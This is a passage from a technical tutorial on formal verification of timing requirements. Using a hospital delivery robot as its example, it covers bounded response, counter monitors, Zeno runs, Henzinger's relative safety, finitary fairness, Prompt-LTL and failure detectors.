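Adding a limit makes the requirement stricter, since a delivery at tick 121 satisfies "eventually" but violates "within 120 ticks". Whether a given robot has a limit it always meets depends on the robot, not the formula. The limits also need no new logic, because if $\mathsf{X}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next tick, then $\Diamond_{\le 2}\,p$ is short for $p \vee \mathsf{X}\,p \vee \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\,p$.

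A specifier has to put a deadline on every "eventually" in the requirement. "The robot delivers within 120 ticks of every request, and after each delivery it eventually returns to its charger" still has a liveness part, because the return has no deadline. In the fourth row, the deadline also changes which lapses are allowed. "Eventually always parked" allows any number of lapses as long as they stop, whereas "parked from tick 28,800 on" allows none after that tick, even if a cleaner pushes the robot aside. The hospital may prefer "back in the bay within 60 ticks of any push", which is a bounded response.

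Bounded response is common enough to have its own entry, *Bounded Response*, in a catalogue of requirement patterns. The entry's example is a machine that must tell its user about a suspected malfunction within 11 time units. The entry also lists a transitivity theorem, which allows a hospital to divide a deadline between pickup and delivery. If the robot picks up a parcel within 40 ticks of every request and delivers it within 80 ticks of every pickup, it delivers within 120 ticks of every request.

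*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number, the maximal response time of a trace. This is the smallest $k$ such that at most $k$ ticks pass between each request and the next answer. A trace meets the 120-tick deadline exactly when this number is at most 120. The number is useful to an engineer who hasn't chosen a limit yet. A log file gives only a lower bound on it, because a later request may wait longer than any so far.

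### A monitor that counts

The monitor in the previous section stored the last 121 states. A single number is enough. Let $a_t$ be the age of the oldest open request at tick $t$, with the value "none" if no request is open. The monitor starts with "none" and updates the value once per tick:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{none} & \text{if the robot delivers at tick } t \\ a_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if it does not, and } a_{t-1} \text{ is a number} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not, } a_{t-1} = \text{none, and a request arrives} \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

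When the value reaches 120, the monitor reports "violated" and keeps that verdict for good.

In the earlier example with wards A and B, the counter climbs from 0 to 89 and goes back to "none" when ward A gets its parcel at tick 90. Ward B's request starts it again at tick 200. At tick 320 it reaches 120 with no delivery, so the monitor raises the alarm while the robot is still on its way.

The counter ignores every request that arrives while an older one is open. It can do so because one delivery answers all open requests. Suppose one request arrives at tick $i$ and another at a later tick $j$, while the first is still open. If the robot delivers by tick $i + 120$, it answers both in time. If it does not, the requirement is violated before the second request is due at tick $j + 120$. The second request can therefore never be the first to miss its deadline, so the monitor reports a violation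 at exactly the tick at which the run becomes a bad prefix.

The argument fails if each delivery answers only one request. Suppose requests arrive at ticks 0 and 10, and a delivery at tick 100 answers the older one. The other is now 90 ticks old, but the counter no longer tracks its age. One counter per ward is enough if no ward has two requests open at once, a condition that *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* calls NoDoubleReq. This condition is also a safety property, so the same monitor can check it. Without it, the monitor has to keep a list of the open requests' ages.

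The counter can equally well count down. *How to approach modelling time?*, a documentation page for Lamport's specification language TLA+, recommends timers that start at a finite value and count down to zero, with the required action due before they reach it. A countdown from 120 reuses the same few values, so the model can return to an earlier state, which it could never do if it recorded the time of each request on a clock that grows for ever.

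### Runs that never reach the deadline

With one state per tick, every infinite trace reaches every tick. Many models of real-time systems instead allow events at any real-valued time. A trace then pairs each state with a clock reading, and the readings in an infinite trace can all stay below some fixed time.

Suppose a ward requests a parcel at second 1 and the robot has 5 seconds to deliver it. The robot corrects the angle of its wheels at second 1.5, at 1.75, at 1.875 and so on, waiting half as long each time. Counting the request as event 0, event $n$ happens at second $2 - 2^{-n}$. The trace has infinitely many events, all before second 2.

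None of these events is a delivery, so the trace violates "a delivery within 5 seconds of the request". But every finite prefix of it ends before second 2 and can continue with a delivery at second 3, which meets the deadline. The trace therefore has no bad prefix, so bounded response isn't a safety property over traces of this kind.

Such a trace is called a Zeno run, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a distance or a time into infinitely many parts. The survey *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) credits the term to Abadi and Lamport's *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time* (1994). It also points out that each step in a Zeno run may take some time, provided that the times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Gaps between events can approach zero without producing a Zeno run. If the events came at seconds 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, the clock would still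 pass second 6 at the 227th event, and the trace would show the missed deadline.

Zeno runs, in which infinitely many actions happen in a finite time, are a defect of models, since no motor can make infinitely many corrections in a second. A verifier may raise a false alarm because the model contains a run that misses the deadline but that no real robot could produce. Or the model may appear to meet a deadline that the robot will miss, because time in the model stops before the deadline.

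Checking a model for this defect can be hard. *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) considers timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks that enable or disable their steps. Deciding whether a timed automaton has a Zeno run is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Deciding whether it has a non-Zeno run is also PSPACE-complete.

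### Safety relative to the progress of time

In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992), Henzinger observes that the usual division into safety and liveness does not fit properties that mention real time. He solves this classification problem by defining both notions relative to an assumption. The definitions and proofs below come from his earlier Stanford dissertation, *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991).

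Let $A$ be the set of traces that meet the assumption. In the notation used earlier for Alpern and Schneider's definition, $P$ is a safety property relative to $A$ if

$$\forall \sigma \in A: \; \sigma \notin P \; \Rightarrow \; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta: \; (\sigma_i\beta \in A \Rightarrow \sigma_i\beta \notin P).$$

Only violations inside $A$ need a bad prefix, and only continuations inside $A$ count as possible repairs.

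For deadlines, $A$ contains the traces whose clock never runs backwards and eventually passes every moment. The Zeno run is not in $A$, so it no longer matters that it has no bad prefix. Any trace in $A$ with a request at second 1 and no delivery by second 6 must reach a state whose clock reads above 6, because its clock passes every moment. The run up to that state is a bad prefix, because the clock cannot go back and so no continuation in $A$ can include a delivery by second 6.

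The proof uses both halves of the assumption. Henzinger's examples show how the class of bounded response changes as one adds them.

| Assumption about the clock | Class of "delivered within 5 seconds" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | liveness | after any finite run, a delivery with an early enough clock reading can still follow |
| it never runs backwards | neither | a reading above 6 without a delivery is beyond repair, but a clock that stands still leaves a violation without a bad prefix |
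| it never runs backwards, and it passes every moment | safety | every violation eventually shows |

Requirements that don't specify a time keep their classification. "Never touches a person" remains a safety property and "eventually delivers" remains a liveness property, as Henzinger proves for all properties that depend only on the sequence of states.

Any property is a safety property relative to a strong enough assumption. If we assume that the robot serves every request, then "the robot serves every request" needs no bad prefixes, because no trace in $A$ violates it. The result is therefore only as useful as the assumption is plausible. For deadlines, the assumption is that time keeps advancing, which it does whatever the visitors in the corridor are doing. A fairness assumption about a busy hospital lift is much more doubtful.

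Henzinger concluded that people who write specifications can state bounded response in the form of a liveness requirement ("a delivery follows, within 120 ticks"), which readers tend to find more intuitive, and prove it with the methods for safety properties, which are often simpler.

### Meeting a deadline by stopping the clock

Henzinger's definition deals with requirements. Abadi and Lamport studied a similar problem that appears when the deadline is part of the system model. They represent time by an ordinary variable, $\mathit{now}$, which holds a real number and never decreases. A deadline is a limit on that variable. For the robot, a second variable, $\mathit{due}$, is infinite while no request is open and becomes $\mathit{now} + 120$ when a request arrives. The specification then requires that no step advance $\mathit{now}$ beyond $\mathit{due}$.

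The formula is very odd when read as a program, because if the robot has not delivered by the time it is due, the clock stops until it does. Abadi and Lamport concede that such a program meets its deadlines "by stopping time, an apparent absurdity". They answer that the formula describes what is supposed to happen and does not prescribe how. It requires only that the delivery comes before $\mathit{now}$ reaches a certain value. Readers assume that the system controls $\mathit{now}$ because ordinary programs control their variables.

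As a safety property, the formula still permits traces in which everything stands still, the clock included. Abadi and Lamport exclude these traces with a separate condition:

$$\mathrm{NZ}: \quad \forall t \in \mathbb{R}: \; \Diamond(\mathit{now} > t).$$

A ticking clock eventually passes every moment, which Lampson counts as a liveness property. Nobody can replace this "eventually" with a deadline, because the deadline would need another clock to measure it.

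The limit on the clock and NZ together imply the original liveness property. If a request stayed open forever, $\mathit{due}$ would keep its value and $\mathit{now}$ could never pass it, which contradicts NZ. Abadi and Lamport use this argument to derive weak fairness for the steps of a message queue from its deadlines. With deadlines in the model, a verifier can rely on one assumption about the clock instead of assuming separately that each possible step eventually happens.

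Adding NZ does not fix a specification whose timing conditions contradict each other. Suppose a rule requires a blood sample to rest in the robot's cooled drawer for at least 150 seconds after the request, but the deadline for delivery is 120 seconds. After a request at second 0, the robot may not deliver before second 150, and the clock may not pass second 120 without a delivery, so the clock can never pass second 120. Adding NZ removes the traces in which this happens and leaves only those in which no ward ever requests a sample. Abadi and Lamport found the same fault in a version of their queue whose minimum delay was greater than its maximum delay, where adding NZ forbade all input.

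They call a specification nonZeno if every finite run it permits can be extended to a trace in which time increases without bound. This is machine closure, the condition that the two laundry-door rules failed. In a nonZeno specification, NZ adds no new safety properties, so one can prove that a deadline is met without using NZ.

Abadi and Lamport also give conditions under which a specification with finitely many timers is certain to be nonZeno. Each deadline has to apply to a step that the untimed specification already allows, all delays have to be positive, and no minimum delay may exceed a maximum delay if the two steps they apply to can be possible at the same time. The rule about the cooled drawer breaks the last condition. A cruder remedy is to set a minimum duration for every step, as the one-state-per-tick model does, but they avoid this because it can complicate the description of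 some systems.

Their paper also distinguishes two meanings of "within 60 seconds" for a step that is not always possible. Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to board a lift that is free for 20 seconds at a time. A volatile timer restarts whenever the lift becomes free, so it never runs out and the robot may wait forever. A persistent timer adds up the free periods, so the robot must board by the end of the third. The difference resembles the one between weak and strong fairness. Neither timer measures the time since the request, which is what matters to the ward.

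Lamport has long held that real time needs no special treatment. Lamport (2005), in *Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple*, represents time as an ordinary variable and timing requirements as timers, and a note on the report, *Real Time is Really Simple* (2005), criticizes hundreds of papers on special real-time logics that are unnecessary for most purposes. Henzinger's dissertation takes the opposite view, arguing that time is continuous, never decreases and grows without limit, that program variables generally have none of these properties, and that ignoring the difference leads to Zeno runs. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Abadi and Lamport have to add conditions that give $\mathit{now}$ exactly these properties. A special logic has the conditions built in, whereas a specifier who uses an ordinary variable has to remember to add them.

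### Late alarms and clocks that disagree

Deadlines create two practical problems for anyone who builds a monitor. The first is when the monitor checks for a miss. In Henzinger's proof, the bad prefix ends at a state whose clock reading is past the deadline, so the monitor can't report a miss until it receives such a state. A monitor that runs only when the robot or a ward sends an event may receive one long after the deadline. Suppose a request made at second 0 has a limit of 120 seconds, and the robot gets stuck behind a bed. If the next event is another ward's request at second 2,000, the monitor reports the miss 1,880 seconds late, and if no event follows, it never reports the miss.

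To fix this, the monitor should set its own alarm for the deadline. The alarm should go off just after second 120, because with real-valued time a delivery at exactly second 120 is still on time. It should also run on separate hardware. If the counter shares a processor with the robot's software and that processor freezes at age 70, the counter freezes too, and the monitor never reports the missed deadline.

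The other problem is that clocks are imprecise, even when only one is used. In Henzinger's model of a digital clock with a one-second step, a reading of 1 can represent any true time between 0 and 2 seconds. Two readings that differ by 120 on the same clock could therefore mean a true wait of 119.1 or 120.9 seconds.

With separate clocks the error can be much larger. Suppose the robot that takes the request stamps it with second 1,000 and a second robot stamps the delivery with second 1,118. If the second robot's clock is 5 seconds behind the first, the logged wait is 118 seconds but the true wait was 123 seconds, which misses the 120-second deadline. In general, if two clocks differ by at most $e$ seconds and rounding is negligible, a logged wait of $d$ seconds means a true wait between $d - e$ and $d + e$. The log proves a miss only if $d > 120 + e$, and rules one out only if $d \le 120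 - e$. A cautious hospital would set its alarm at $120 - e$ and accept some false alarms. Unless someone resets the clocks, $e$ grows. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts in a million gains 4.3 seconds a day.

Disagreeing clocks can make time appear to run backwards. If a delivery comes two seconds after its request and the delivering robot's clock is five seconds slow, the combined log places the delivery before the request. Then the assumption that the clock never decreases fails, and the first row of Henzinger's table applies. A late message with an early time stamp can cancel a missed deadline that the monitor has already reported. So a monitor that merges logs from several robots can't give a final verdict until no more early stamps can arrive.

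### The end of a mission

Most robots work in shifts. If the hospital judges the robot when it returns to its charger for the night, "eventually" can only mean "before the end of the shift". *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) applies Alpern and Schneider's definitions of safety and liveness to finite traces, allowing only finite continuations. A requirement is then a safety property exactly when it is closed under prefixes, meaning that if a mission satisfies it, so does the same mission cut short at any point.

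Unlike a deadline, the end of the mission does not turn "eventually delivers" into a safety property. A mission without a delivery violates the requirement, but a longer mission with the same beginning could have satisfied it, so there is no bad prefix. Geatti and colleagues show that the response property also remains a liveness property. The end of the mission acts as a deadline that is not known in advance, and a monitor has nothing to report until the mission ends. If the hospital fixes the shift in advance at 28,800 ticks, the deadline is known, and "eventually delivers" becomes "delivers within 28,800 ticks".

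If the deadline is the end of the shift, earlier requests allow more time for a response. A ward that makes a request at the first tick may wait the whole shift, but a request at the last tick must be answered at that same tick, or the mission violates the response property.

Other formulas change meaning when the mission is finite. "The robot is at its charger infinitely often" then holds exactly when the robot is at its charger at the last tick. So does "from some moment on, the robot stays at its charger", although the two requirements differ for a robot that runs forever.

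A requirement with a deadline can also stop being a safety property when traces are finite. Geatti and colleagues take the formula $\Box(p \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,q)$, for example "at the tick after every badge scan, the drawer opens", which is a safety property on infinite traces. A mission that ends at the moment of a scan violates it because there is no next tick, but one more tick with an open drawer would have satisfied it, so the formula is not a safety property on finite traces. They fix this by replacing "next" with a weak version that also holds if the mission ends first.

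The 120-tick deadline has the same weakness. Suppose a request arrives at tick 100 and the robot delivers at tick 150. The full mission satisfies bounded response, but if it is cut off at tick 130, the request is unanswered. Under the strict reading, the shortened mission violates the requirement, so the requirement is not closed under prefixes and is therefore not a safety property. Under the weak reading, "within 120 ticks, unless the mission ends first", the shortened mission satisfies the requirement, and the requirement is a safety property.

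A verifier also has to mark which runs count as complete missions. Many models treat every finite part of a run as a run itself. Geatti and colleagues show that no such model can satisfy "eventually delivers", because the empty run contains no delivery. Without the empty run, the requirement holds only if the robot delivers at the first tick. "At its charger infinitely often" then means the robot never leaves its charger, since it has to be there at the last tick of every run, however short.

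For the hospital, the advantage of the weak reading is that a robot is not at fault for a request that arrives one tick before closing time. But if the robot can end its own mission, it could avoid the deadline by switching itself off when a request is 119 ticks old, much as Abadi and Lamport's model could avoid a deadline by stopping the clock. The hospital should therefore use its own clock to end the shift, and pass any open request to the next shift without resetting the request's age.

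## When a system that eventually succeeds has a fixed time bound

For some systems, "eventually" already implies a deadline. If a finite model of the hospital robot serves every request in every run without relying on a fairness assumption, then a single number of steps, called a uniform bound, limits the wait for every request in every run. Other systems also serve every request but have no uniform bound, so they violate every deadline the hospital could choose.

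### Finite models

Suppose a model has $n$ states and no fairness assumptions, so that in each state the system may take any available step, whatever it did before. If every request gets a delivery in every run, then each delivery comes at most $n-1$ steps after its request. The proof assumes a longer wait and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose a request arrives at step $t$ of some run and the robot does not deliver at any of the $n$ steps from $t$ to $t+n-1$.
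2. At least one of the model's $n$ states is a delivery, so at most $n-1$ different states can occur during this wait. Some state therefore occurs twice, at steps $i$ and $j$ with $i<j$.
3. The steps from $i$ to $j$ lead from this state back to itself. The model allows the robot to take them again, and to go on repeating them for ever.
4. The resulting run has a request at step $t$ and no delivery from then on, which contradicts the assumption that every request gets a delivery.

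*From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, outlines the same argument with the number of states as the bound. The corridor model used earlier for the ranking function, with ten cells to go and no visitors, reaches the limit of $n-1$ steps exactly. It has 21 reachable states (two for each distance from ten cells to one, with the lamp on or off, plus one for arrival), and the robot arrives after 20 steps.

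For most models the number of states is far too large to serve as a deadline. Thirty on/off variables give more than a billion states, which at one tick per second means a limit of 34 years. The proof shows that a bound exists, but it usually doesn't give a useful one.

The argument covers events that show in a single state, such as a delivery, but not requirements like "from some moment on, the robot stays parked". Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state counterexample, which fits a robot that starts in its bay, may stay there for any length of time, may then make one trip, and afterwards parks for good. Every run satisfies the requirement, but for every $k$ there is a run in which the robot leaves only after $k$ ticks, so there is no fixed tick after which the robot stays parked in every run. A robot that never leaves its bay also satisfies the requirement, so extending the first stay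 forever does not produce a violation.

Kupferman and colleagues observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as shorthand for a deadline they have not yet set. That reading is justified for the response property in a finite model without fairness assumptions, but it can be wrong for "eventually always parked" even in such a model.

### A single delivery in an infinite model

Models often have infinitely many states because they contain numbers with no upper limit, such as a count of past deliveries. A single eventuality can still have a bound in such a model. Suppose the robot starts in a given state with one parcel, each state has only finitely many possible next states, and the robot delivers the parcel in every run. Then some fixed number of steps is enough to deliver the parcel in all runs.

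The proof uses König's lemma, which states that a tree with infinitely many nodes contains an infinite path if each node has only finitely many children. Here the nodes are the finite runs in which the robot has not delivered yet, and the children of a run are the runs that extend it by one step. If there were no bound, the tree would contain runs of every length, so the starting state would have infinitely many descendants. Because it has only finitely many children, at least one of them would also have infinitely many descendants. Repeating the argument from that child gives an infinite path, which is a run in which the robot never delivers. This contradicts the assumption.

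König's lemma does not give a formula for the bound. It also does not extend to the response property, because the model may be in any of infinitely many states when the next request arrives, and each state may have a different bound.

Both proofs construct an infinite run from finite pieces and assume that the system can produce it. This requires the system's set of traces to be a safety property, meaning that a trace is possible whenever all its finite beginnings are. Alur and Henzinger note in *Finitary Fairness* that this is true of any program that a computer executes step by step. A fairness assumption breaks this condition because it removes some infinite traces but keeps all their finite beginnings.

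### Four systems without a uniform bound

Suppose that surgery and paediatrics always have a parcel waiting and that the robot chooses one of the two wards before each trip. A model of this needs only two states. Under the fairness assumption that the robot visits each ward infinitely often, paediatrics eventually gets its parcel. However, the robot may make any finite number of trips to surgery first, so the wait has no bound. The loop argument fails here because the run it constructs, in which the robot goes to surgery for ever, violates the fairness assumption.

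Even without a fairness assumption, there may be no bound if a single step offers infinitely many choices. Suppose a technician enters how many test laps the robot must drive before its first delivery. If the model allows every natural number, it needs infinitely many states, and the starting state has infinitely many next states, so König's lemma does not apply. The robot always finishes its laps and delivers, but no fixed number of ticks is enough for every run. On a real robot, a two-digit keypad would restore the bound by limiting the technician to 99 laps.

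Fairness can have the same effect with finitely many choices at each step. Alur and Henzinger describe a program with a counter that starts at zero. The program keeps adding 1 until it switches to counting down, and it stops when the counter is back at zero. Weak fairness guarantees that the switch happens and that the countdown doesn't stall, but it doesn't limit how high the counter goes first. To prove termination, a ranking function has to give the states before the switch a value greater than any countdown could start from. No natural number is large enough, so Alur and Henzinger use $\omega$, the first infinite ordinal.

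The last system has neither a fairness assumption nor any choices. Suppose a new request arrives after each delivery, and the robot reads its whole list of past requests before serving the new one, so that the $n$th delivery takes $n$ ticks. The response property holds because every request gets its delivery. But this one run violates every bounded response property, since for any limit of $k$ ticks, request number $k+1$ takes longer. With a limit of 120 ticks, the robot would pass a test of 120 deliveries and fail on the next. The loop argument does not apply because the list keeps growing, so no state repeats. König's lemma gives a bound of $n$ ticks for the $n$th request, but no single bound holds for all requests.

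### What the bound may depend on

Two conditions fall between "eventually" and "within 120 ticks". Both require some limit on the wait without specifying its value, but they differ in whether the limit may vary from run to run. Let $w(\sigma,i)$ be the number of ticks that the $i$th request in trace $\sigma$ waits for its delivery.

| Requirement | In symbols | A robot that meets this requirement but not the one below |
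|---|---|---|
| response | $\forall\sigma\;\forall i\;\exists k:\; w(\sigma,i)\le k$ | its $n$th delivery takes $n$ ticks |
| finitary response | $\forall\sigma\;\exists k\;\forall i:\; w(\sigma,i)\le k$ | a technician enters any number $m$ at the start, and every delivery in that run takes $m$ ticks |
| promptness | $\exists k\;\forall\sigma\;\forall i:\; w(\sigma,i)\le k$ | every delivery in every run takes 300 ticks |
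| bounded response | $\forall\sigma\;\forall i:\; w(\sigma,i)\le 120$ | (strictest requirement) |

In *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) explain that finitary response allows any response time, as long as response times do not grow without bound from one request to the next. They leave the bound unspecified because designers usually don't know what bound is achievable.

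Promptness requires a uniform bound, which Kupferman and colleagues express in Prompt-LTL, a logic that adds the operator $\mathsf{F_p}$, "promptly eventually", to ordinary temporal logic. A system satisfies a formula with $\mathsf{F_p}$ if there is a number $k$ such that all its traces satisfy the formula when every $\mathsf{F_p}$ is read as "within $k$ ticks". They leave $k$ out of the specification because it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, it may change when the system changes, and a large $k$ can make the automaton for the formula very large.

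For a single parcel in a single trace, promptness adds nothing to "eventually", since any parcel that arrives does so after some number of ticks. Promptness requires one number that works for all traces. Kupferman and colleagues therefore point out that a set of traces cannot, in general, represent a Prompt-LTL formula. This puts promptness outside Alpern and Schneider's classification, which applies only to sets of traces. Finitary response is a set of traces, and it is a liveness property because after any finite run the robot can serve all open requests and be punctual from then on.

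A monitor can't refute either of these requirements, since the unstated limit may be longer than every wait so far. A hospital that asks for delivery "within some fixed time" therefore gives up the main practical advantage of a deadline. Promptness is more useful during design, when an engineer can check it to find out whether a specific time limit is worth looking for.

### Finitary fairness

Alur and Henzinger apply an unstated limit to fairness assumptions. Ordinary weak fairness forbids postponing a possible step forever. Finitary weak fairness also requires each run to have some number $k$ such that the system never leaves a step possible for more than $k$ consecutive moments without taking it.

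In the example with two wards, a schedule is $k$-bounded if the robot never makes more than $k$ trips in a row to the same ward. For each fixed $k$, the set of $k$-bounded schedules is a safety property. A schedule meets the finitary assumption if it is $k$-bounded for some $k$. Suppose the robot goes to surgery once, then to paediatrics, then to surgery twice, then to paediatrics, then to surgery three times, and so on. This schedule is fair, because the robot visits both wards infinitely often, but it violates the finitary assumption.

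The general definition works for any fairness assumption $F$:

$$\mathrm{fin}(F) = \text{the union of all } \omega\text{-regular safety properties contained in } F.$$

A property is $\omega$-regular if a finite automaton can recognise exactly the traces in it. If $F$ is "$p$ infinitely often", then $\mathrm{fin}(F)$ contains the traces that have some bound $k$ such that every stretch of $k$ states includes a $p$. If $F$ is "$p$ eventually", then $\mathrm{fin}(F)$ is the same as $F$, because each trace in $F$ reaches $p$ after some finite number of states.

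Alur and Henzinger argue that the stronger assumption still covers real implementations. If a scheduler makes no random choices and has finite memory, it has some finite number of states, $k$. If it is fair, it can't postpone a process more than $k$ times in a row, because it would return to an earlier state and could then postpone the process forever. For processes on separate machines, the assumption follows from limits on speed. For example, if a step takes robot A between 1 and 3 seconds and robot B between 2 and 5 seconds, A can't take more than six steps while B is working on one. Some such bound exists whenever step times have a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum. A scheduler that tosses a coin before each trip is an exception, since its schedules are almost certainly fair but almost certainly not bounded.

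Finitary fairness alone does not guarantee a deadline for the hospital's deliveries. For every $k$, some $k$-bounded schedule starts with $k$ trips to surgery, so no single time limit for the first paediatrics parcel holds under all schedules. Alur and Henzinger prove that, for finite-state programs, finitary fairness establishes exactly the same temporal-logic properties as ordinary fairness.

The benefit appears in programs with infinitely many states, like the one that counts up and then down. Alur and Henzinger add a variable $b$ to it, with an arbitrary starting value, that limits how long the program may postpone a step. The ranking function can then use natural numbers, without $\omega$, and its starting value of $2b^2+2b+1$ bounds the number of steps once $b$ is chosen. For $b=5$ the bound is 61 steps, while counting the steps directly gives a maximum of $(b+1)^2$, which is 36.

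A system can have a uniform bound only if its fairness assumption is bounded too. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) states that non-trivial Prompt-LTL specifications of concurrent processes can hold only under bounded fairness, because a scheduler could otherwise introduce delays of any length. The hospital could therefore replace "the robot eventually boards the lift" with "the robot boards by the third time the lift is free". To express this bound in ticks, it also needs a limit on how long the lift can stay busy.

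### Computing the smallest bound

In a finite model without fairness assumptions, one can compute the smallest uniform bound for the response property by first removing all states in which the robot delivers. The remaining states that the robot can reach from a request contain no loop, because a loop would let the robot continue forever without delivering. The smallest bound is the length of the longest path through these states, plus one step for the delivery. In the corridor without visitors, the longest path visits 20 states in 19 steps, and one more step brings the robot to the ward, so the smallest bound is 20 steps.

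For more complicated requirements, Kupferman and colleagues describe a logic by Alur and others in which the time limits are variables. A hospital could write "every request gets a delivery within $x$ ticks" and ask whether some value of $x$ makes the formula true for its robot, or which value is best. Prompt-LTL is a special case with only upper limits, and this restriction allows a much simpler algorithm for deciding whether a bound exists.

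The smallest bound can be very large even if the specification is short. Kupferman and colleagues construct formulas of length proportional to $n$ that require an $n$-bit counter to reach $2^n-1$ promptly. The system has to count through all the values, so the wait is exponential in the length of the formula. With 30 bits, it exceeds a billion steps. The hospital could not learn the length of the wait from a proof of promptness alone.

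If the controller doesn't exist yet, the smallest bound depends on which controller the designer chooses. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) addresses how to find a bound close to the smallest that any controller can achieve. "Doubly exponential" means that the computing time can grow roughly like $2^{2^m}$ for a formula of length $m$. Kupferman and colleagues show that deciding whether any suitable controller exists is already this hard, which makes the computing time less discouraging.

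### Response time as a quantitative property

One can also state finitary response and promptness using the maximal response time that *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* assigns to each trace. Finitary response means that every trace has a finite maximal response time. Promptness means that a single finite number bounds the maximal response times of all traces. When the technician can enter any $m$, each trace has a finite maximal response time, but no single finite number bounds them all.

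Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, extend safety and liveness to such functions by asking which claims about the final value a finite run can refute. Let $\Phi$ assign a number, possibly infinite, to each trace. Then $\Phi$ is a quantitative safety property if

$$\forall \sigma\;\forall v:\quad \Phi(\sigma)<v \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ge 0:\; \sup_{\beta}\,\Phi(\sigma_i\beta)<v.$$

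In a quantitative safety property, whenever the claim "the value is at least $v$" is false, some finite prefix of the run rules it out, whatever happens afterwards. Co-safety is the same condition for claims of the form "the value is at most $v$". In a quantitative liveness property, there is at least one false claim of the form "the value is at least $v$" that no finite observation rules out.

Suppose the robot has so far served three requests, after 90, 40 and 110 ticks.

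| Quantity | What the log already refutes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| shortest response time | "at least 41 ticks" | safety |
| longest response time | "at most 109 ticks" | co-safety |
| long-run average response time | nothing | liveness and co-liveness |

The average so far is 80 ticks, but the robot's future performance could still move the long-run average to any value. If a contract promises a long-run average below 60 ticks, the hospital can therefore never prove from a log that the supplier has broken it. An average for each calendar day avoids this problem because the hospital can check it once all of that day's requests have been served, or once one has waited so long that the average can no longer meet the limit.

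Boker and colleagues also note that the average can be infinite even if every request gets an answer. The robot with the growing list is an example, since its first $n$ deliveries take $(n+1)/2$ ticks on average, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) scores how well a system satisfies its specification on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score falls as the wait gets longer. If each tick multiplied the score by 0.99, a delivery after 120 ticks would score 0.30 and one after 121 ticks only slightly less. Under a 120-tick deadline, the first would succeed and the second would fail. The gradual scale seems closer to what a ward experiences, unless the parcel is a sample that spoils at a known time.

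### Robots on a network

Robots that cooperate by radio depend on timing assumptions about the network. In a fully asynchronous network, every message eventually arrives, but it can take arbitrarily long. If robot A doesn't answer, robot B can't tell whether A has broken down or its answer is still on the way. B also can't guarantee a delivery within any fixed time if it first needs a message from A.

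Agreement can be impossible to guarantee even without a deadline. Suppose two robots must agree on which of them will take a request, and either may break down. Alur and Henzinger cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result that under ordinary fairness, no algorithm can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if one process may fail. Under finitary fairness, an algorithm exists for processes that communicate through shared memory. It works in rounds, and a process that finds a conflict in round $r$ pauses for $r$ steps before it adopts a preference for the next round. Once $r$ exceeds the unknown limit $k$ on postponement, the pause is long enough for the other process to finish writing its own preference, so the two no longer miss each other's preferences.

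The robots therefore agree in every run, even though nobody knows $k$. The time they need depends on $k$, so the hospital can't set a deadline for the agreement until it has an upper bound on $k$. Alur and Henzinger also show that no algorithm with finite memory can solve the problem, even for two processes. Their own algorithm needs round numbers that can grow without limit.

Partial synchrony lies between an asynchronous network and one with fully predictable timing. It assumes a limit $\Delta$ on message delay and a limit $\Phi$ on how long a working process can go without taking a step. In some versions the limits are unknown, and in others they hold only after an unknown moment called the Global Stabilization Time. Tran, Konnov and Widder (2021), in *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors*, analyse the case in which $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ are unknown but hold from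 the start.

The algorithm they verify, by Chandra and Toueg, lets processes detect which others have crashed. Every process regularly sends "alive" to the others. If process B receives nothing from process A for a certain number of ticks, the timeout, it suspects that A has crashed. If an "alive" message from A then arrives, B withdraws the suspicion and increases the timeout by 1. The algorithm has two liveness requirements. Eventually Strong Accuracy requires that from some moment on, no working process suspect another working process. Strong Completeness requires that every working process eventually suspect each crashed process and never stop suspecting it.

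In an asynchronous network the algorithm violates Eventually Strong Accuracy, because messages from a working robot may go on arriving just after each new timeout. Under partial synchrony this can't continue. Tran and colleagues find a threshold $g$, which depends only on $\Delta$ and $\Phi$, such that a receiver with a timeout of at least $g$ never suspects a working sender:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{timeout} \ge g \;\rightarrow\; (\mathit{both\ working} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{suspected})).$$

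This is a safety property. It implies the liveness property because "alive" messages keep arriving and each one that corrects a mistake raises the timeout. If $g$ is 20 and the timeout starts at 12, B can wrongly suspect A at most eight times.

The limit is on the number of mistakes, not on when the last one happens. Messages might arrive quickly for a year before one first takes the full $\Delta$ ticks and causes a false suspicion. Eventually Strong Accuracy has the form "eventually always", like "the robot stays parked from some moment on", and here too there may be no fixed tick after which it holds. Tran and colleagues obtain a safety property by counting mistakes instead of ticks.

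Tran and colleagues do use a deadline for Strong Completeness. After A crashes, an auxiliary variable counts the steps for as long as B has not suspected A. The safety property requires B to suspect A when the count reaches a limit $g'$. They describe $g'$ as depending only on $\Delta$ and $\Phi$. This fits the runs in which B's timeout starts at $6\Phi+\Delta$, but if B starts with a longer timeout, it will take longer to suspect A.

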